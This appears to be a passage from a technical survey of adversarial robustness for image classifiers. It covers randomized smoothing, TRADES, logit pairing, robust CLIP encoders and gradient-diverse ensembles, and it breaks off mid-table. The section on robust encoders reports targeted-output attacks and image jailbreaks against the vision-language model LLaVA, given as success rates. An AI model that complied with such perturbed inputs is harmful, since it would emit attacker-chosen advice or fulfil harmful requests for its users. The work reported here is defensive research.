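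Sampling also limits the radius that the program can report. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the bound on p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. A million votes would raise the radius only to 4.35σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero beyond this limit, even for a network that never changes its answer. Increasing σ extends the limit but lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet.

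| Noise level σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at the L2 radii where this σ did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

These figures come from 500 test images, so each has a sampling error of about two points. Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

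An attacker can exploit this rule. The theorem guarantees only that the original class would still win with unlimited votes. A change just inside the radius can reduce that class's lead to almost nothing, causing a program with a limited number of votes to abstain. A system that must always answer needs another way to handle such inputs, such as sending them to a person.

### Effects of stability and consistency penalties on certified accuracy

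The more consistently the base classifier predicts the same class under noise, the higher p_A and the larger the radius. Li and colleagues used stability training for this purpose before Cohen and colleagues published their formula. On CIFAR-10 they reported a certified accuracy of 65.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and an accuracy of 80.5% on unaltered images, compared with 58.7% and 68.8% for the best competing method. Their bound on the radius was looser than Cohen and colleagues' formula. For σ = 0.25 and vote probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives about 0.26 instead of 0.32.

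Li and colleagues also claim that stability training generally works better than noise augmentation. In Jeong and Shin's later comparison, it did so only on MNIST, and only slightly. On CIFAR-10, stability training had a slightly smaller average certified radius than augmentation at all three noise levels. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the loss, which trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to match those predictions on noisy ones, whereas smoothing requires good predictions only on noisy images.

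Their own *consistency* penalty leaves out the clean image. It draws m noisy copies of each image, averages the network's probabilities over them to get a mean prediction F̂, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x+\delta_i),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x+\delta_i),\,\hat F\big)\Big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target and λ is the weight. The first term is ordinary noise augmentation, and the second pulls each noisy prediction towards the mean. Two copies are enough in practice. With only one, the copy would be its own mean and there would be nothing to compare.

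The table shows Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5. The average certified radius counts a wrong prediction as a radius of zero. SmoothAdv trains on inputs perturbed by an attack on the smoothed classifier, and MACER maximises an approximation of the certified radius.

| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
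| Noise augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 hours |
| Stability training, weight 2 | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | – |
| Consistency, weight 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% | – |
| Consistency, weight 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 hours |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 hours |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 hours |

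With a weight of 10, the consistency penalty lowers accuracy by less than one point at radius 0 and raises it by more than 14 points at radius 1. A weight of 20 helps only at the larger radii. SmoothAdv still certifies slightly more inputs at radius 1.5 but takes almost three times as long to train. These results come from single runs, although repeated runs on MNIST differed very little. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 29% to 37% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 57% to 54%.

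The consistency penalty can also make a network collapse, though it takes a larger weight. On MNIST with σ = 1, accuracy was 92.5% with a weight of 20, 81.6% with 35 and 11.3% with 40. The collapsed network's certified accuracy was also 11.3% at every listed radius. This constant value is the clearest symptom of collapse, because when a network always predicts the same digit, every vote is unanimous and each image of that digit gets the largest possible radius.

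A collapsed network can look better than a working one when certified accuracy is given only at a large radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the collapsed stability-trained network certified 10.0% of images at radius 2.25, compared with 7.6% for the working network trained with noise augmentation. A report on a smoothed classifier should therefore include certified accuracy at several radii, starting from zero.

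### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the guarantee from single inputs to a bound on the error over the whole data distribution, and reports that penalising the layers' spectral norms improves certified robustness. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) refines the estimate of the radius and averages the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes. In their 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues still name two obstacles to wider use: each prediction takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

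Smoothing compares well with the deterministic certificates on accuracy. LipNeXt's best certified accuracies on ImageNet are 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, whereas the smoothed ResNet-50 networks of 2019 reached 49% at 0.5 and 37% at 1. Both gaps are larger than a sampling error of two points.

On CIFAR-10, which network ranks higher depends on the radius. Jeong and Shin's consistency-trained network with σ = 0.25 classifies 75.9% of images correctly, so it cannot match the 81.7% that the largest LipNeXt certifies at a radius of 0.14. At a radius of 0.5, however, it certifies 57.6%, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the easier radius of 0.42. LipNeXt also benefited from generated training images.

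Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much less suitable for L-infinity requirements. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only L2 balls, and that researchers have tried other noise distributions to certify other shapes. On CIFAR-10, the L2 radius of 0.32 from the example covers all L-infinity changes only up to about 1.5/255.

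At 110 seconds per image, one of the 2019 graphics cards would still need 64 days to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by smoothing, whereas LiResNet's deterministic certificates for the same images take less than a minute. Smoothing is therefore more practical for occasional decisions that can wait a minute or two than for a system that must certify every frame of a video.

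## Stability training with perturbations found by search

A network can be stable under random noise and still fail under attack, because noise rarely points in the direction that changes the output most. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with Zheng and colleagues' noise penalty. It classified 94.64% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.15% after a 20-step gradient attack at an L-infinity radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. Later versions of stability training therefore replace the noisy copy of the input with one made by searching for the perturbation that changes the output most.

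### The inner search and the outer step

The training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_0(x) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and the other symbols keep their meaning from the noise version. The inner search looks for the perturbation δ that moves the output furthest, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that movement.

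For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' program takes a batch of 128 images and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each. The search can't start from the original image because D is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero. The program then runs ten steps of projected gradient descent on D, with a step size of 0.007 and a radius of 0.031. It treats the resulting copies as fixed, computes the task loss and the penalty, and updates the weights once.

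Each step of the search takes another forward and backward pass. According to Zhang and colleagues, training with such a search is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### Virtual adversarial training

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning from unlabelled images. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for an image and for a perturbed copy, with a limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation. The penalty uses the network's own prediction in place of a label, so it can be applied to any image, labelled or not.

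Their search needs only one round. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. The worst perturbation of length ε then points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and power iteration can find it, as it finds a spectral norm. The program never has to build H. It picks a random unit vector d and computes the gradient of D at a tiny distance along d, which is proportional to Hd. Scaling this gradient to length ε gives the perturbation.

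The number of classes helps explain why one round is enough. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, even with 3,072 input values. The first multiplication by H removes the part of d that has no effect on the prediction. A random perturbation of the same length keeps that part, so its average penalty is at most 9/3,072, or 0.3%, of the penalty for the worst perturbation. Miyato and colleagues found no substantial improvement from further rounds, and they put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

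With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the method reduced the test error from 6.67% to 5.81%, compared with 6.30% for random perturbations of fixed length. The advantage was larger with only 4,000 labels, where the error was 14.87% for the searched perturbations and 18.56% for the random ones. All these errors are for unaltered images. The quadratic approximation becomes unreliable for larger perturbations, where a search needs several steps.

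### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, TRADES, for robustness. It adds the worst difference in class probabilities to the loss on clean images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for ℒ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the second term. It also extends the method to unlabelled images by using the predictions of a normally trained network as the reference.

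Ordinary adversarial training, as in Mądry and colleagues' work, minimises the classification loss only on the perturbed image. TRADES uses separate loss terms for accuracy and stability, and the weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two with a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a boundary within ε of every point, so an attacker can change every answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answers.

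The same conflict appeared on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%. A larger network with a weight of 6 reached 56.61% under attack and 84.92% on unaltered images, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%, so a longer attack of the same kind found few additional failures, though a different kind could still find more.

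### What the TRADES theorem bounds

The theorem behind TRADES is about the *robust error*, the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. The robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the *boundary error*, the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary.

For two classes, let the sign of a single score f give the prediction, and let φ be the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a). The theorem then states that

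$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big(R_\varphi - R^*_\varphi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

R_rob is the robust error and R_φ is the average hinge loss on unaltered inputs. The asterisks mark the lowest ordinary error and the lowest hinge loss that any classifier could achieve. The last term is an upper bound on the boundary error. If some allowed x′ lies on the other side of the boundary from x, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is above 1. Every vulnerable input adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged, so the average is at least the share of vulnerable inputs.

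This step requires the true maximum. Suppose λ = 1 and f(x) = 2, and the worst allowed change lowers the score to −0.5. The product of the two scores is −1, so the input should contribute 2. If the search instead stops at a point with a score of 0.6, the product is 1.2 and the program records a contribution of 0. The computed right-hand side can therefore fall below the robust error it is supposed to bound. Brau and colleagues describe the same problem in adversarial training, where an approximate search makes the optimiser minimise only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

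Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the bound is by training a network to separate handwritten 1s from 3s. At a radius of 0.1, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. But they approximated the maximum with a 20-step attack, so the experiment can't detect harmful changes that the attack missed. The theorem also covers only two classes, and they call the extension to more classes a heuristic.

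### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known failure of a searched stability penalty is the method that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, with a claim about ImageNet. The method penalises the L2 difference between the logits (class scores before the softmax) for a clean image and its perturbed copy. Unlike TRADES, it searches for the copy that maximises the classification loss instead of the one whose output differs most from the clean image's.

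| Method | What the search maximises | What the outer step reduces | Search needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Classification loss on the perturbed copy | The same loss | Yes |
| Virtual adversarial training | Divergence between the two predictions | Loss on labelled clean images, plus the divergence | No |
| TRADES | Difference between the two predictions | Loss on clean images, plus the weighted difference | No |
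| Adversarial logit pairing | Classification loss on the perturbed copy | Classification loss, plus the distance between the logits | Yes |

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained and tested with targeted attacks, which try to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They reported the lowest accuracy across several attacks at an L-infinity radius of 16/255. Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images gave 3.9% accuracy, and adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. Earlier defences had reached at most 1.5%.

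Their attacks used at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each, which can move a pixel by at most 20/255 in total. The allowed range is 32/255 wide, so a search that starts in the wrong place or changes direction may run out of steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) repeated the test in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the original evaluation code from its default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard projected gradient attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the model assigned the attacker's chosen class to 98.6% of the images and classified 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, it classified 0.1% correctly.

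Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Near some of them, the defended network's loss surface was lower and bumpier than an undefended network's. Gradient descent needed more steps on this surface, but with perturbations of up to 16/255, both networks' accuracy fell to roughly zero. The penalty had obfuscated the network's gradients, making harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them.

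The 27.9% and the 0.6% may come from different models. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from unreleased models. The new test therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it does not directly refute the published figure. It leaves open whether logit pairing helps when the network also trains on perturbed images, the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended.

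Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined that version in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They also tested two methods from the paper that proposed it, which need less computation and don't use a search. *Clean logit pairing* penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, and *logit squeezing* penalises large logits. The table gives accuracies under attack. In "half adversarial training", half of each batch consists of perturbed images.

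| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Training | Default attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| | The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Half adversarial training | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| | The same with adversarial logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
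| TinyImageNet, 16/255, targeted | Kannan and colleagues' released model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| | Full adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| | The same with adversarial logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The strongest attacks combined larger steps, more steps and many random starting points, up to 10,000 per image on MNIST. On TinyImageNet, the released model did best under the default attack and worst under the strongest one. Adversarial logit pairing kept a gain of about three percentage points on CIFAR-10, but its 0.2-point gain on TinyImageNet amounts to two of the 1,000 test images. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a loss surface that still hinders the attack.

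A test with a fixed number of steps can therefore be biased towards defences whose weaknesses are hardest to find. Anyone who uses a searched penalty should test with more steps than the training search used, and keep adding steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling. The high scores for clean logit pairing under default settings were themselves a warning, because there is no obvious reason why pulling together the logits of unrelated images would make a network resist attacks.

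### Robust image encoders

The same search can stabilise embeddings. CLIP, a widely used pair of networks, maps images and texts into a shared space where matching images and texts lie close together. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of texts such as "A photo of a cat". Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, feed embeddings from CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

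An earlier defence, TeCoA, fine-tunes the encoder so that its embeddings of perturbed ImageNet photographs match those of the texts for their correct classes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two disadvantages. The method can distort embeddings of anything outside the ImageNet classes. Its training also uses only the angle between embeddings, so their lengths can change freely, even though vision-language models use embeddings without normalising them.

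Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. For every image x it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where φ is the encoder during fine-tuning and φ_orig a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. Because z = x is one of the allowed choices, a small maximum also keeps the clean embedding close to the original. Other software can then use the new encoder without retraining. The frozen reference also prevents the collapse that threatens other stability penalties, since an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be far from most of the originals.

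Schlarmann and colleagues prove that cosine similarities to texts also stay close to their original values. Each changes by at most twice the distance between the new and original embeddings, divided by the length of the original embedding. If that distance is 1% of the length, no similarity changes by more than 0.02.

They fine-tuned separate encoders at L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 4/255, with ten search steps per image and two passes through ImageNet. This took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. The table shows LLaVA's performance with different encoders, and CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets outside ImageNet. CIDEr scores measure how well captions match those written by people, and higher is better.

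| Encoder and training radius | Captions (CIDEr), unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, 4/255 | Classification, unaltered | Classification, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

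At the same training radius, FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on unaltered images. Under attack the two are close, except on captions. On ImageNet, TeCoA is clearly better, with 44.3% at 4/255 compared with 33.3%, because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. Some datasets also had much larger losses than the averages suggest. On satellite photographs, training with FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6% to 18.3%.

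Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six target texts with 25 images each and 10,000 attack steps. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time, even at 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. With FARE trained at 2/255, it succeeded in 2.0% of cases at 4/255. They write in their abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" with the robust encoder, which is too strong. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and a better attack might succeed more often. They found their own attack much less successful with only 500 steps.

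The defence also helped against *jailbreaks*, images that make a model comply with harmful requests. At a radius of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful prompts when it used the original encoder and with 15 when it used FARE. Without perturbation, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed images with guidance from high-quality texts, to address the limitations of TeCoA's class names and FARE's text-free search.

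### The best results under attack on CIFAR-10

The usual benchmark for defences of this kind is accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three percentage points above the previous best. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict robustness from model size, the amount of training data and the quality of generated images. They found from these formulas that earlier record models had used more computation than their robustness required.

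The same formulas predict that robustness will grow slowly and level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that achieving a much better result through scaling alone is impractical. The most robust model in the leaderboard that Bunzel analysed in 2026 reaches 75.28%, only about one point above the earlier result. This fits the forecast, although two results are weak evidence for a long-term trend.

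Part of the predicted limit may come from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the attacks had altered the pictures so much that they no longer matched their original labels. The study was small, so the estimate is rough, but if it is about right, a radius of 8/255 is too large for some of these 32 × 32 pictures. A classifier that kept its original answer on every perturbed image would then sometimes be wrong about what the image shows.

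## Training ensembles whose gradients point in different directions

An ensemble is a group of models used together to make predictions, usually by averaging their class probabilities, though some designs draw one member at random for each prediction. A perturbation that fools one member often fools the others, because a step that raises one network's loss also raises the loss of any network whose input gradient points in a similar direction. Gradient diversity training is meant to make the members' gradients point in different directions, so that no single small perturbation harms every member.

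### The length of the average gradient

An attacker who wants to raise the members' average loss follows the average of their input gradients. Suppose that n members have gradients g₁ to gₙ, each of length 1, and that the cosine between two different gradients is c on average. The squared length of the average is

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} g_i\cdot g_j .$$

The n terms with i = j each equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) terms equal c on average, so the length is

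$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}} .$$

If the members' unit-length gradients all point the same way (pairwise cosine similarity c = 1), their average has length 1 for any number of members n, and the ensemble is as sensitive as a single model. If they are perpendicular (c = 0), the average has length 0.577 for three members and 0.447 for five, so a small L2 perturbation has to be 1.73 or 2.24 times as long to raise the average loss by the same amount. With c = 0.5 for every pair, the length never falls below 0.707, however many members there are. Since a length can't be negative, c can't be the same for every pair and lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five. The average gradient is zero at that value.

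The calculation of this gain describes the loss only close to the input, where the gradients barely change, and it assumes that the gradients have equal lengths. If three perpendicular gradients have lengths 10, 1 and 1, the longest dominates their average, which has a length of 3.37. That is 84% of their mean length, compared with 58% when the lengths are equal.

The benefit of gradient diversity also depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If each of three gradients occupies a different third of the picture, their cosines are zero and an L2 attack is 42% less effective. An L-infinity attack is just as effective as before, because every pixel may change by the full ε and each third can receive the change that harms its member most. Penalising the cosine therefore doesn't guarantee any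 gain under L-infinity, the norm used in most of the experiments below.

### Gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, wanted to reduce the largest cosine between any two members' gradients. Because a maximum is awkward to optimise, they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the *gradient alignment loss* (GAL):

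$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big),$$

where J_a is the loss of member a. Training minimises the average cross-entropy of the members plus λ times GAL, with λ = 0.5. The approximation is loose, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. A pair with a cosine of 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a perpendicular pair, so the penalty behaves more like one on the average cosine.

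Switched-off ReLU units put many zeros into the input gradients, and the penalty provides no training signal through products that are zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on noisy copies of the images so that the models' gradients would differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

GAL was designed to defend only against attackers who don't know the ensemble's weights. In the tests, the attacker trained a separate ensemble of five models with the same architectures and data, and used it to compute the perturbations. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.03, the most successful of five attacks left 8.6% accuracy for an ordinary ensemble and 50.0% with GAL. At 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. At the smaller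 radius, training on perturbed images from a fixed, pre-trained model did better than GAL alone, with 65.9% accuracy, and adding GAL raised this to 71.3%.

### Controlling length as well as direction

Minimising GAL pushes every cosine towards −1, which is impossible for more than two members. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, blame this for unstable training and set the lowest possible value as the target instead:

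$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\cos(\nabla f_i, \nabla f_j) + \frac{1}{k-1}\Big)^2 .$$

Here k is the number of members and f_i is member i's score for the class it predicts. Another penalty keeps one member from dominating:

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Big(\|\nabla f_i\| - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|\nabla f_j\|\Big)^2 .$$

L_eq makes the gradients equally long at each input but doesn't shorten them, which is left to other defences such as adversarial training. The combination is called gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR).

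Their theorem follows from the length of the average gradient. Suppose all k gradients have length l and the same cosine c with each other, and a perturbation r lowers every member's score by at least δ. The average score then also falls by at least δ, so to first order

$$\|r\| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{l\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}} .$$

The bound is infinite at c = −1/(k − 1), because no small change can lower all the scores at once. The printed theorem requires only that each score change by at least δ in absolute value. This condition is too weak, because when two gradients are opposite, a short perturbation can raise one score while lowering the other. The argument holds only if all the scores fall, as they do in the attack defined before the theorem.

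An attacker usually doesn't need to fool every member. If fooling two of three is enough and the cosine c between their gradients is −0.5, the average of the two gradients has length √((1 − 0.5)/2), or 0.5, so the perturbation has to be only twice as long as for a single member. With four members at the optimal cosine of −1/3, fooling three takes a perturbation three times as long as for a single member.

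Dabouei and colleagues searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that fools an ensemble of four networks. The shortest they found was 2.75 times as long as for the most robust single member on MNIST, 2.5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times on CIFAR-100. These ratios are too high if the search is worse at finding short perturbations for the ensemble than for its members. In a three-network ensemble trained without L_eq, the attack changed the joint prediction by fooling on average only 37% of the members, or about one network.

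Dabouei and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble with full knowledge of its weights. On CIFAR-100, a ten-step projected gradient attack at an L-infinity radius of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 11.4% for an ordinary ensemble of three models, 14.0% with GAL and 29.2% with GPMR. When they combined GPMR with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy at a radius of 0.02 rose from 32.1% to 57.7%.

That experiment calls for caution because running the same search from the original image instead of a random starting point left 68.5% accuracy, although starting from the original was the stronger attack against adversarial training alone. GPMR shapes the gradients at the original image, so they may steer a search that starts there in the wrong direction. The paper's check for obfuscated gradients used random noise, which gives little evidence about chosen perturbations.

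### Smoothness and the bounds behind TRS

Perpendicular gradients at one point do not stop transfer if the gradients turn quickly. Take two losses that depend on two input values,

$$\ell_F = x_1 + 10x_2^2, \qquad \ell_G = x_2 + 10x_1^2 .$$

At the origin, the gradients of F and G are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero. A step of 0.3 along F's gradient raises F's loss by 0.3 but G's by 0.9. If the coefficient on the squared terms were 0.1 instead of 10, the same step would raise G's loss by only 0.009.

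Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turned this idea into bounds on the probability of transfer. They call a model β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs, so β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Consider an attack that tries to make both models predict a particular wrong class, using an L2 perturbation of at most ε. Transfer means that both models classify the original input correctly and both give the attacker's class for the perturbed one. Its probability is at most

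$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. The numerator adds the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's class on any unaltered input, B is the greatest gradient length, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input.

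The square root is the length of the average of the two unit gradients. For any perturbation, the cosine between its direction and at least one of the two gradients is no larger than this length. The term βε² allows for the gradients changing direction as the input is perturbed.

As a made-up example, let the average losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.5. The bound is 13.3% when the gradients point in the same direction and only falls to 11.2% when they are perpendicular. Halving the gradient length as well lowers it to 7.6%. But if βε² rises to 2, perpendicular gradients of the original length give a bound of 68%.

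There is also a lower bound. For an attack that always succeeds on F, the probability of transfer is at least

$$1 - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon + c_F}{\varepsilon + c_G} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + c_G}\sqrt{2-2S'},$$

where η_F and η_G are the error rates on unaltered inputs and S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients. The numbers c_F and c_G compare the change in each model's loss with its gradient length. c_F is a maximum over all inputs with a smoothness term added, and c_G is a minimum with the same term subtracted. The formula agrees with the intuition that more similar gradients make transfer more likely, but it is very weak. For two identical models c_F is at least c_G, so the bound is never above zero, although transfer between them is certain.

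The two bounds mainly explain the choice of penalty. Neither works as a certificate for an ordinary network. Nobody can compute the largest cosine over all inputs, and the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where units switch on or off, so β is generally infinite.

For each pair of members, TRS (short for Transferability Reduced Smooth) adds

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\big| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\| + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|\big).$$

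The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the target. GPMR seeks negative cosines, but Yang and colleagues avoid them because opposite gradients make the two models contradict each other. The term with λ_b uses projected gradient descent to find a nearby point where the gradients are longest and then shortens them there. Shorter gradients reduce B directly. Yang and colleagues argue that they also tend to reduce β, which is too difficult to penalise directly.

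### Diversity of predictions

An earlier kind of ensemble training diversifies the members' outputs instead of their gradients. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scale this vector to length 1. If these vectors form the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is det(MᵀM), the squared volume that they span. It reaches its maximum of 1 when they are perpendicular. Training adds the regulariser ADP (adaptive diversity promoting), which rewards

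$$\alpha\,H(\bar F) + \beta\log\det(M^\top M),$$

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction F̄ and β is now just a weight. The entropy is necessary. Without it, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 100%, and there is no probability left over to diversify.

With three members, ten classes and the published weights α = 2 and β = 0.5, their formulas give an optimal predicted probability of about 59% for the correct class. Each member spreads the remaining 41% over three wrong classes that no other member uses. Members can therefore disagree about the second most likely class while agreeing on the correct one. On CIFAR-10, training this way also slightly lowered the ensemble's error on unaltered images, from 6.78% to 6.56%.

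None of this constrains the input gradients. Three members that favour different wrong classes may all lose confidence in the correct class when the image changes in a single direction. Dabouei and colleagues make this objection and add that an attacker who knows the weights can use the gradients of the diversified predictions to fool all members at once.

### Results under attacks on the whole ensemble

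Pang and colleagues tested ADP against attacks that used full knowledge of the ensemble, but these took only ten steps of size ε/10, too few to cross the whole allowed range. Yang and colleagues trained their own ADP and GAL ensembles and attacked them with 50 steps. The table gives accuracies in per cent under projected gradient descent, at L-infinity radii on a scale from 0 to 1. DVERGE uses adversarial training to make the ensemble members rely on different fragile features.

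| Ensemble | Attack steps | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
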